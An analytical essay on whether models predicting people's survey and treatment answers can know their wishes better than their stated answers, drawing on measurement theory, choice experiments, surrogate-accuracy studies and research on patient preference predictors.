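Likes do contain information about more than personality. Kosinski's 2013 study used them to predict age, gender and substance use without first estimating personality scores. Bleidorn and Hopwood point out that liking the brand Hello Kitty predicted being young as well as high openness and low conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. A trait score built from such Likes will partly measure age, which helps to predict many other things. Bleidorn and Hopwood also doubt whether some Likes are meaningfully related to the traits they predict. For instance, liking "Getting Money" strongly predicted low neuroticism.

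Similarly, the LLM ratings evidently reflected gender in ways that the self-ratings did not. In Peters and Matz's sample, women rated themselves higher than men did on agreeableness and neuroticism, while both LLMs rated women higher than men on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. Adjusting for gender barely changed the correlations between LLM ratings and self-ratings, so those correlations, the usual measure of accuracy, would not have revealed this.

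Substance use is the hardest of the four outcomes to explain away. People reported it themselves, which should have favoured their self-ratings. Maharjan, Jin and colleagues also note in *Intersection of Big Five Personality Traits and Substance Use on Social Media* that personality traits are known predictors of it. But a person's Likes may include pages related to substance use, such as those of a brewery, a nightclub or a campaign to legalise cannabis. Researchers could remove such pages, retrain the model, and check whether its scores still predict substance use among people of the same age and gender who gave themselves the same ratings. If they did, it would be reasonable to think the scores captured something about those people's personalities that their self-ratings did not.

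## Whether the stable part of a person's answers is what they want

A model that predicts answers well would also know what people want if the following argument worked:

1. A model can estimate the stable component of a person's answers better than one of their answers does.
2. The stable component is the person's wish.
3. So a model can know the person's wish better than one of their answers does.

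Step 1 is correct for any model whose validity is above √r, and even an average of three earlier answers meets that condition. Step 3 follows if step 2 is also correct. But writers seldom argue for step 2, which the name "true score" makes easy to assume without noticing.

### What a true score is

Lord and Novick define a person's true score as their expected answer. The imaginary interviews in which Marta forgets each answer come from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, whose thought experiment they borrow. In his example, a Mr Brown isn't sure how he feels about the United Nations. If he says he is in favour in 60% of the interviews, his true score is 0.6. That score describes his wavering, and he may have no firmer opinion.

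*Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (Borsboom, 2003) contrasts Lord and Novick's definition of the true score with the astronomers' theory of errors, on which they modelled their own theory. A planet has a position whether or not anyone measures it. Astronomers who average their measurements assume that the errors cancel, and a bent telescope would make that assumption false. Lord and Novick instead define the true score as the average answer, so the errors around it cancel by definition. Bias in the questions therefore cannot create a gap between the average answer and the true score.

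Borsboom adapts an example from Lord and Novick to show how a true score can differ from the fact it is supposed to measure. Suppose a test detects Alzheimer's disease in 80% of the patients who have it, and misses the rest because of random equipment failures. If 1 means having the disease and 0 means not having it, the correct value for a patient who has it is 1, but the true score is 0.80. The most frequent result would still be correct, because this test is right more often than it is wrong.

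A true score can also be stable without measuring anything of interest. Borsboom imagines a test in which people say whether they would like to be a military leader, work out a sum, and say whether they are over six feet tall. The tester then multiplies each person's total by the number of letters in their name. Everyone has a true score on this test, and the results would probably be highly reliable.

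A true score is also specific to a particular test, which is a problem for step 2. If Marta's answers average 5.4 when the interviewer calls the policy a "road charge" and 6.1 when he calls it a "clean air charge", she has two true scores for one policy. But the change of wording doesn't give her two different wishes about it. So the stable component is at best evidence of what a person wants, and how good that evidence is depends on the question.

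### A bias that never varies

Suppose the council plans a homeless shelter at the end of David's street and sends an interviewer to ask the neighbours how much they support it. On a scale from 1 to 7, David's real support is 3. He thinks opposition sounds heartless, so he always adds about two points. His answers average 5, with a noise variance of 1.

A perfect model of David's answers predicts 5 every time. Its average squared error is 1 against his next answer, the lowest possible, but 4 against his wish. A single answer from David has an average squared error of 5 against his wish, of which 4 comes from bias and 1 from noise. So the model predicts his wish slightly better than a single answer does, but only because it removes the noise, and it keeps all of the bias.

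A model can lose even that small advantage if it learns more about people's biases than about their wishes. Suppose the variance of all residents' answers is 1, of which 0.40 comes from their wishes, 0.24 from differences in how much they shade their answers, and 0.36 from noise. Wishes and shading are unrelated. The reliability is 0.64, and one answer correlates with people's wishes at √0.40, or 0.63. Now take a model trained on data that mostly show who likes to appear generous. Its predictions correlate at 0.80 with the shading and 0.60 with the wishes, so their correlation with the next answers is

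0.80 × √0.24 + 0.60 × √0.40 = 0.39 + 0.38 = 0.77.

That is far above the retest correlation of 0.64 and close to the ceiling of 0.80. But the model predicts what people want slightly worse than one of their own answers does (0.60 against 0.63). Retest data can't show this, because the correlation would still be 0.64 if it came entirely from what people want.

Whether an influence counts as bias or noise also depends on how researchers ask. If the same earnest council officer visits David each time, his shading is part of the stable component. If some interviewers seem to support the shelter and others seem to oppose it, part of his shading changes from visit to visit and becomes noise. Borsboom makes a more general complaint about textbooks, which explain random error as the effect of things that vary between repetitions, such as a headache or noisy children outside. The repetitions are imaginary,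 he argues, so those things vary only because the theorist has decided they should.

### Slips, moods and changes of mind

Even when a person's answers have no consistent bias, whether their most common answer is a better guide to what they want than their latest one depends on why their answers vary.

The argument works best for slips. If Marta wants the road charge but ticks the wrong box one time in twenty, her latest answer is right 95% of the time, while her most common answer over many interviews is almost certain to be right. The argument fails when slips outnumber intended answers, as they do on her clinic's pre-ticked form.

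Whether to discount a passing mood depends on the question. The road charge would apply every day, so Marta's average answer over many days is probably a better guide than her answer on a day when she has sat in traffic. If the question is what she wants for dinner, the right answer depends partly on her mood this evening, and a model that always predicts her usual dish will sometimes order the wrong one. In a family of economic theories called random utility models, preferences themselves shift with mood and circumstances. According to these theories, each choice is right for the moment when the person makes it, so the modal answer doesn't correct any error.

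When someone changes their mind, their latest answer is a better guide to what they want than their earlier ones. Suppose Ben opposes a road charge in four interviews, then reads the plans and supports it in the fifth. His most common answer is still "against", so a model that relies on it will be out of date. We can't tell from his fifth answer alone whether he changed his mind or answered by mistake. A sixth would help, because he would probably go back to "against" if the fifth was a mistake.

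### People who vary on purpose

People also sometimes give different answers to the same question because they want to. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students at a Californian university to choose between pairs of lotteries. In one hard question, one lottery paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal probability, and the other paid 32, 45 or 56. In other questions, one lottery was clearly better. The students knew they would be paid for one randomly chosen round, at 20 tokens to the dollar.

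In one part of the experiment, students answered the same questions again after several others, without warning, and 90% changed their choice on at least one question. In a later part, each question appeared three times in a row, which the students knew in advance, and 71% still changed their choice on at least one. Nearly all of this variation was on the four hard questions.

Slips and moods can't easily explain why someone would choose differently a few seconds later on a question they know is the same. On the hard questions, students took a median of 7 seconds to answer the first of the immediate repeats and 2 seconds to answer each of the next two. Two seconds is about as long as it takes to move the mouse, so they don't seem to have thought the question through again. Agranov and Ortoleva also asked the students to explain their choices, and two assistants who didn't know the purpose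 of the study sorted the explanations. Among the 52 students who had varied on immediate repeats and whom both assistants classified the same way, 41 said they had varied deliberately. Six said they had changed their minds about which lottery was better, one was indifferent, and nobody reported a slip.

A student who varies his answers on purpose wants the mixture, rather than his most common answer or his latest one. Suppose he picks the safer lottery twice and the riskier one once. Since only one round counts, he has given himself a two-thirds chance of the safer lottery and a one-third chance of the riskier one. If he keeps choosing in those proportions, a model that always predicts the safer lottery will predict his next choice more accurately than his last choice would. But if the experimenters used the model's predictions in place of his choices, he would lose the mixture he wanted.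 A model that picked at random in the same proportions would preserve the mixture but predict his choices less accurately.

It is less clear that these students would want the mixture on reflection. One wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options." When only one round pays, varying can't raise the average payment above that of the better lottery, so this student may have misunderstood the rules. Students may also have taken being told that a question would appear three times as an invitation to vary. But 29% of students paid a token at least once to have the computer flip a coin for them, which is harder to dismiss. Half of the 26 students in a follow-up with stakes ten times as high also varied. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) replicated the variation and found that neither task difficulty nor mental load could explain it.

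The habit also appears outside gambling. In two more follow-ups, 34% of 47 students varied when choosing between payments at different dates, and 42% of 57 did so when dividing money between themselves and two others. But all these choices had payoffs that a person could hedge. Marta has nothing to hedge when she gives an opinion on the road charge, so deliberate mixing probably explains much less of the variation in surveys.

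### Unstable moral choices

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) studied choices for which hedging would be a strange motive. Participants saw pairs of fictional patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. They completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs in each. Six pairs appeared repeatedly, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice. Nineteen participants in the first study and 52 in the second answered enough questions to be included.

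In the second study, each of the six pairs appeared twice per session. Three pairs were meant to be easy, and on those people made their usual choice about 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

These percentages measure how often a person's answers match their most common choice, so they are higher than self-agreement. Given how much the participants differed from each other, the figures for the controversial pairs imply self-agreement of roughly 80%. A model that knew everyone's most common choice would match about 87% of their answers, seven points more than their own repeated answers would. So step 1 of the argument holds here by a good margin.

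Whether the usual choice is the one people want depends on why they sometimes chose differently. Few of these departures seem to have been slips. After each choice in the second study, a window showed participants which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back, but they went back in under 2% of trials. Unusual choices also took longer. For one controversial pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for usual ones.

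Boerstler and colleagues found that the closeness of the decisions explained inconsistency better. They estimated how much weight each participant gave to details such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. On the controversial pairs, participants were less consistent when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores, with a correlation of 0.43 between the score gap and consistency. A participant who finds two patients about equally deserving may not mind which of them gets the kidney, though Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients would mind very much. If the participant doesn't mind, their most common choice is no closer to what they want than their latest one, because they have no preference between the patients.

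The longer response times could support either answer. Someone might usually choose at a glance and occasionally stop to notice how long the other patient has waited, which would make the unusual choice the more considered one. But people also take longer when they are torn, and the answer they give then may be no better than their usual one.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time on average, compared with 89% for models fitted to choices made by a fixed rule. They take the difference as evidence that people changed their way of deciding between sessions. However, the fixed rule had no noise, and noise in a person's answers would also make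 the models disagree, even if the person's way of deciding had stayed the same. We therefore can't use the comparison to work out how often the latest answer reflected a real change of mind.

### Whether there is a settled wish to find

The examples of Marta and the others assume that people already have wishes, which they can report accurately or inaccurately. Some psychologists doubt that this is usually true. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people compared a bet with a high chance of a small prize and a bet with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the likelier prize but then put a higher price on the other bet. If they had been reporting an existing preference, they should have ranked the bets the same way whether choosing or pricing them. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference as they answer, and that how we ask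 affects what they construct.

A constructed preference can be very stable. Suppose a person chooses the bet more likely to win 19 times out of 20, but also prices the other bet higher 19 times out of 20. A model could predict the person's responses to each kind of question with 95% accuracy, but the two responses can't both be what the person prefers. The choice of question partly determines what the person ends up wanting. Step 2 fails in such a case because the person had no wish before the question was asked, so the stable component has nothing to match. The same reasoning also counts against saying that the person's latest answer missed their real wish.

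Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people were most likely to construct their preferences when the options are unfamiliar or when their aims conflict, as they do in the controversial kidney choices. They didn't claim that people construct all their preferences. People who have bought the same coffee for years already know whether they like it.

The economist Charles Plott took the opposing view, that people have consistent preferences but need practice, with real consequences, before their choices reliably show them. He called this the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). In 1979, he and David Grether had repeated the bets experiment with real money, hoping to discredit the result as it applied to economics, but the inconsistency persisted. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott accepts that direct tests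 can reject the theory of rational behaviour, and defends keeping it because no alternative achieves as much. That is a good reason to use the theory for studying markets, but it isn't evidence that Marta has a settled wish about a road charge.

Agranov and Ortoleva argue that discovery can't explain their results, because students who were learning what they liked should have become consistent, and 71% still varied near the end. This is a weak test of Plott's idea, because the students never saw the outcome of a lottery until the experiment was over and so had little to learn from. The share who varied on hard questions fell from 90% to 70%, but by then the questions were also being repeated immediately and the students were told about the repeats, so the fall is hard to interpret.

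If Plott is right, a person does have a wish that the stable part of their answers could match, but it may match only after they have enough experience. Suppose Chloe's answers on the road charge average 2.5 before it starts. After a year of quieter streets and faster buses, they average 5 and stay there. A model fitted to her earlier answers could estimate the 2.5 almost perfectly, but a single noisy answer from the end of the year would almost certainly be closer to what she wants. She can find this out only because she lives with the charge every day. Most people will never choose who receives a kidney, and those who answer questions about it have no such experience to correct their answers.

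## When a model could know a wish better than the stated answer

Marta does not want her medical records shared, but at eight visits out of ten she leaves the "yes" box ticked on her clinic's form. A model that had learned from her messages to her doctor could correctly identify her wish at visits where her answer on the form does not reflect it.

A model could know Marta's wish better than her stated answer only if she has a settled wish, because otherwise neither her answer nor the prediction can be correct. Her answers must sometimes misreport that wish, since a model can't improve on answers that are always right. The model must also make different mistakes from hers. One that had learned only from check-ins would repeat her error at every visit. Finally, something other than a single answer must be able to show whether her answer or the prediction was right. Otherwise, nobody could tell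 which was wrong when they disagreed, or find out how accurate the model is.

### Standards for judging who was right

Averaging many answers removes slips and passing moods, but not a mistake that the person makes every time. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) asked older adults in Switzerland whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped, and how likely a 70-year-old is to leave the hospital alive after receiving CPR outside the hospital. While 65.2% wanted CPR, only 9.3% knew the odds of survival, and people who overestimated the odds were more likely to want it. Someone who believes that CPR usually works will probably ask for it in every interview, so averaging their answers will not remove the mistake.

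Reflection can correct a mistake like this if somebody explains the odds and gives the person time to think. But it may also create a new wish instead of revealing an old one, and people often reflect with others. In advance care planning, for example, patients discuss future treatment with doctors and relatives while they still can. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point out that patients may feel pressure to stress family or religious values and play down their wish for personal freedom. David, who thinks opposing the homeless shelter sounds heartless, could consider the question for a month and still add his two points.

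People can be careless even when a choice has real stakes, as Marta is when she doesn't read her form. Real choices also depend on whom the person is dealing with. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which tell staff not to attempt CPR. It attributes the difference to historical mistrust and to cultural differences in what people want. A patient who would accept such an order from a doctor he trusted may refuse it because he suspects the hospital of giving up on him. A model that learned from his refusal would mistake distrust for a wish to have CPR. Records of choices can also be wrong. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in medical records agreed with patients' expressed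 preferences only 30.2% of the time.

Later satisfaction reflects what people learn by living with an outcome, as Chloe did with the road charge. But people may grow used to an outcome they didn't want, and they can't compare it with the one they didn't get. In medicine, some will have died before anyone can ask them. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes a planned test with data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, in which the researcher can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. The results would therefore leave out patients who wanted doctors to let them die and whose doctors did so, which could make a model that always recommended treatment look more accurate than it was.

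These standards fail for different reasons, so agreement between several of them is the best evidence available. If Marta says no whenever she reads the question, and is angry to learn that the clinic has shared her records, the ticked box was wrong.

### When a model and an answer disagree

Suppose a clinic asks 1,000 patients whether researchers may use their records. Half of them want to allow this and half don't, and each patient's answer has an 85% chance of matching their wish. A model correctly predicts the wishes of 90% of the patients, and its errors are unrelated to theirs.

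| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's answer right | 765 | 85 |
| Patient's answer wrong | 135 | 15 |

The model disagrees with 135 + 85 = 220 patients and is right about 135 of them, or 61%. That is far below 90%, because a patient's answer is good evidence too. A model with an accuracy of 75% would disagree with 325 patients and be right about only 35% of those. In general,

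odds that the model is right = (model's usual odds of being right) / (patient's usual odds of being right).

For the better model, this is (0.90 / 0.10) / (0.85 / 0.15) = 9 / 5.67 = 1.59, which again gives 61%. So with only one answer to go on, it makes sense to follow the model only when it is more accurate than the patients.

Suppose the clinic asks the 220 patients again, and their second answers are also right 85% of the time, whatever they said first. Of the 135 who were wrong, about 115 change their answer and 20 repeat it. Of the 85 who were right, about 72 repeat their answer and 13 change it. The model is therefore right for 20 of the 92 patients who repeat their answer (22%) and 115 of the 128 who change it (90%).

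If the clinic asks again whenever a patient's first answer disagrees with the model, and follows the second answer, it will be right about 187 of those 220 patients, compared with 135 if it follows the model. Its overall accuracy will be 95%, higher than the model's 90% or the patients' 85%, and it will ask fewer than a quarter of the patients twice. Once a patient has repeated an answer, the model would be the better guide only if its accuracy exceeded 97%.

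More overlap between the model's errors and the patients' would raise the 61%. Suppose both are wrong about the same 50 patients instead of 15. They then disagree about only 150 patients, and the model is right about 100 of those, or 67%. But the 50 shared mistakes go unnoticed, because the model's prediction matches the patient's answer and the clinic has no reason to ask again.

Asking again also helps much less if patients repeat their mistakes. Suppose the form reads "Tick here if you do not object", and 100 of the 1,000 patients misread it every time, while the other 900 make a mistake once in 18 answers. First answers are still right 85% of the time. But when a patient repeats an answer that differs from the model's prediction, the chance that the model is right rises from 22% to 54%. The second form would need clearer wording to catch the misreading. Similarly, someone who overestimates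 how often CPR works needs to hear the survival figures before being asked again, and David might need an anonymous ballot.

In the original example, the model would match 78% of first answers, and 74.5% of patients would give the same answer twice. The clinic couldn't tell from those figures alone that the model had correctly predicted 90% of patients' wishes.

### Patients who cannot speak

When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia, nobody can ask them again what they want. Doctors then usually turn to a surrogate, in most cases a relative, who should try to decide as the patient would have. Ethicists call this substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that treatment should follow the answer. A model can help only with the factual question.

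Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise 16 studies that tested how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and surrogates guessed their answers. Over 19,526 pairs of responses, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't help. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median accuracy of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%, and lists a small 1994 study in which such conversations did help.

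In these figures, noise in the patients' own answers counts as surrogate error. If patients' answers matched their wishes 85% of the time, as at the clinic, even a surrogate who always knew the patient's wish would match only 85% of the answers. A match rate of 68% would then mean that surrogates were right about patients' wishes 76% of the time, provided their errors were unrelated to the patients'.

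A high match rate may require very little knowledge of the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered treatments for a stroke. Surrogates correctly predicted the choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients chose the drug, so a stranger could have done slightly better by always guessing that. Cohen's kappa was between −0.02 and 0.18 across the four scenarios, close to the agreement expected by chance. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* overstates this by saying that surrogates are no more reliable than chance, since a coin flip would be right only half the time, but they may often be no better than a guess based on what most patients want.

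Doctors could instead rely on what patients said while they could still speak, if those preferences last. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that asked seriously ill patients about their care at least twice. In ten of those studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Among the better studies, each additional round of questions was associated with an increase of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who changed.

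Murali and colleagues conclude that these preferences are unstable, but they counted a patient as changing if any answer differed, and noise alone would produce much of this pattern. If patients had settled wishes but gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, 18% of them would appear to change over two rounds of questions, and 52% over seven rounds, the most in the review. Some of the changes were probably real, because several studies linked them to patients' health, mood or understanding of their prognosis. If a patient has really changed their mind, predictions based on their older answers may be wrong.

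### Patient preference predictors

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. (Both did better than 68% probably because these scenarios were easier than average.)

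In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted large surveys to record people's treatment preferences along with their age, religion, education and other characteristics. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would want. Critics replied that a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on what other people of the same age and religion prefer.

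In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tried to answer this objection by proposing an LLM trained further on one person's emails, health records, questionnaire answers and similar material. They describe a 26-year-old woman, S, who is in a persistent vegetative state and left no instructions. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey-based predictor might indicate that most young women like her would not want it, while a personalised one might indicate from her own writing that she would. The proposed system would also estimate how certain S was and how much she would want her family involved in the decision.

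In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) report what they say is the first working predictor built with machine learning. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans to predict whether each would want CPR. One version used demographic data, another used the kind of data found in health records, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with a best accuracy of 70.6%.

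That is a modest achievement, because most people in this population may want CPR anyway. In Meier and colleagues' study, which used the same survey programme, 65.2% of respondents wanted it. If the share was similar among these participants, always predicting "yes" would have been only about five percentage points less accurate than the predictor. The predictor was also tested against a single stated preference from each person, so the test shows that a model can guess people's answers better than their partners can, but not that it can correct an answer. A model trained on such answers will learn partly from people who want CPR because they overestimate how well it works.

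Still, a predictor at this level could be useful alongside a surrogate. Suppose a surrogate is right 68% of the time and the model 70.6%, wishes for and against are equally common, and the errors are independent. When the two disagree, the model is right 53% of the time, which is little reason to overrule the surrogate. They are right 84% of the time when they agree, though the real figure is probably lower because both may tend to predict what most patients want, and so be wrong about the same unusual patients.

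Tests of LLMs have given mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of 28 choices between cancer treatments by each of 50 simulated patients, and it predicted 20 more with 70.5% accuracy. In a 2026 conference abstract, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on choices between donor kidneys by 605 simulated patients. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% after one earlier choice to 80.0% after five. But a statistical model fitted to real patients had generated these choices, so each simulated patient had fixed preferences, which real patients may not have.

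*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports worse results for moral choices about which patient should receive a kidney. Showing LLMs 20 of a person's earlier choices did little to improve their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices was 82% accurate in one setting and 76% in another, so the choices contained useful information about the person that the LLMs mostly failed to use.

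In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues suggest that a personalised predictor might reach something like 85%, which would be much better than most surrogates. They take the figure from an early version of the study by Park and colleagues, who also had LLMs simulate the participants' survey answers. There, however, 85% was a share of people's own consistency, not a rate of correct predictions. Since people matched their own answers about 80% of the time, the simulations matched about 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of them, which is no higher than the average for surrogates. (The comparison is rough, because many of the survey questions had more than two options.)

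Researchers must also decide what a predictor should predict. On a BMJ blog, developers of a tool for CPR decisions describe choosing between the instruction in a patient's file, the one the patient would have wanted, and the one that patient and doctor would have agreed on. Earp and colleagues think a predictor should look for the treatment that fits the patient's values, even if the patient would have chosen otherwise. For example, it shouldn't rule out drugs given through a needle just because the patient had a morbid fear of needles.

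This makes the predictor harder to test. Earp and colleagues propose comparing its predictions with what competent people say they would want in imagined situations, and with what patients say shortly before losing capacity and after recovering. A prediction that correctly discounted a fear of needles would count as wrong if the patient still refused the needle. Earp and colleagues accept that no test can settle the matter completely, because a patient who recovers may no longer want what they wanted before.

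### The authority of a person's answer

Even a perfect prediction would not give a surgeon permission to operate. Suppose Femi is fully conscious and refuses an operation, but a model that is right about 99% of patients predicts that he wants it. If patients' answers are right 85% of the time and the other assumptions from the clinic hold, there is a 95% chance that the model is right. The surgeon still may not operate, because Femi's refusal is a decision about his own body as well as evidence of his wish, and he is entitled to make that decision even if he gets it wrong. Similarly, a vote counts even if the voter misread the ballot paper and chose the wrong candidate. The 95% chance is a good reason to check that Femi understood the question, but not to ignore his answer.

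This objection is weaker for patients who cannot speak, because they have no current decision to override. Starke and Jox (2024) nevertheless argue in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that predictors don't respect patients' autonomy. In Earp and colleagues' summary of the argument, respecting a patient requires understanding their personal reasons, which comes from knowing the person and their life. Starke and Jox both later worked on the Swiss predictor.

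Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment, even if nobody knows why. They add that a predictor could point to its evidence, such as an old email the patient wrote after a friend's father had a stroke, saying he would never want to live like that. An LLM's explanation may not reveal how it arrived at its prediction, but relatives can read the email, judge how much it matters, and still make the treatment decision themselves.

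Surrogates seem to want this arrangement. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients, 21 of whom supported the use of predictors. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests, not what the patient would have chosen. A common view was that surrogates should decide how to use a prediction, whatever the patient would have preferred. Leaving this to surrogates doesn't fully answer the objection about authority, because their decision isn't the patient's either. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people say in advance whether they would want a surrogate or a predictor to guide their treatment. A prediction would have some authority if the patient had chosen to rely on it.

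When patients can still take part, *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* allows AI to prompt questions but not to replace the patient's current account. Diaz Milian (2025) proposes a living will prepared with the help of a personalised predictor, and Earp and colleagues favour a similar scheme in which people would approve or edit the predictions while they still could. This would let people correct the model before anyone relied on it. But a patient in a hurry may approve a pre-filled living will without reading it, which is also the weakness of the ticked box on Marta's clinic form.

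It would be safer to ask patients first and then compare their answers with the model's predictions. Where the two differed, a doctor could ask again in different words, without revealing the prediction. If patients saw the prediction first, some would change a correct answer to match it, and the second answer would no longer be independent evidence of what they want.
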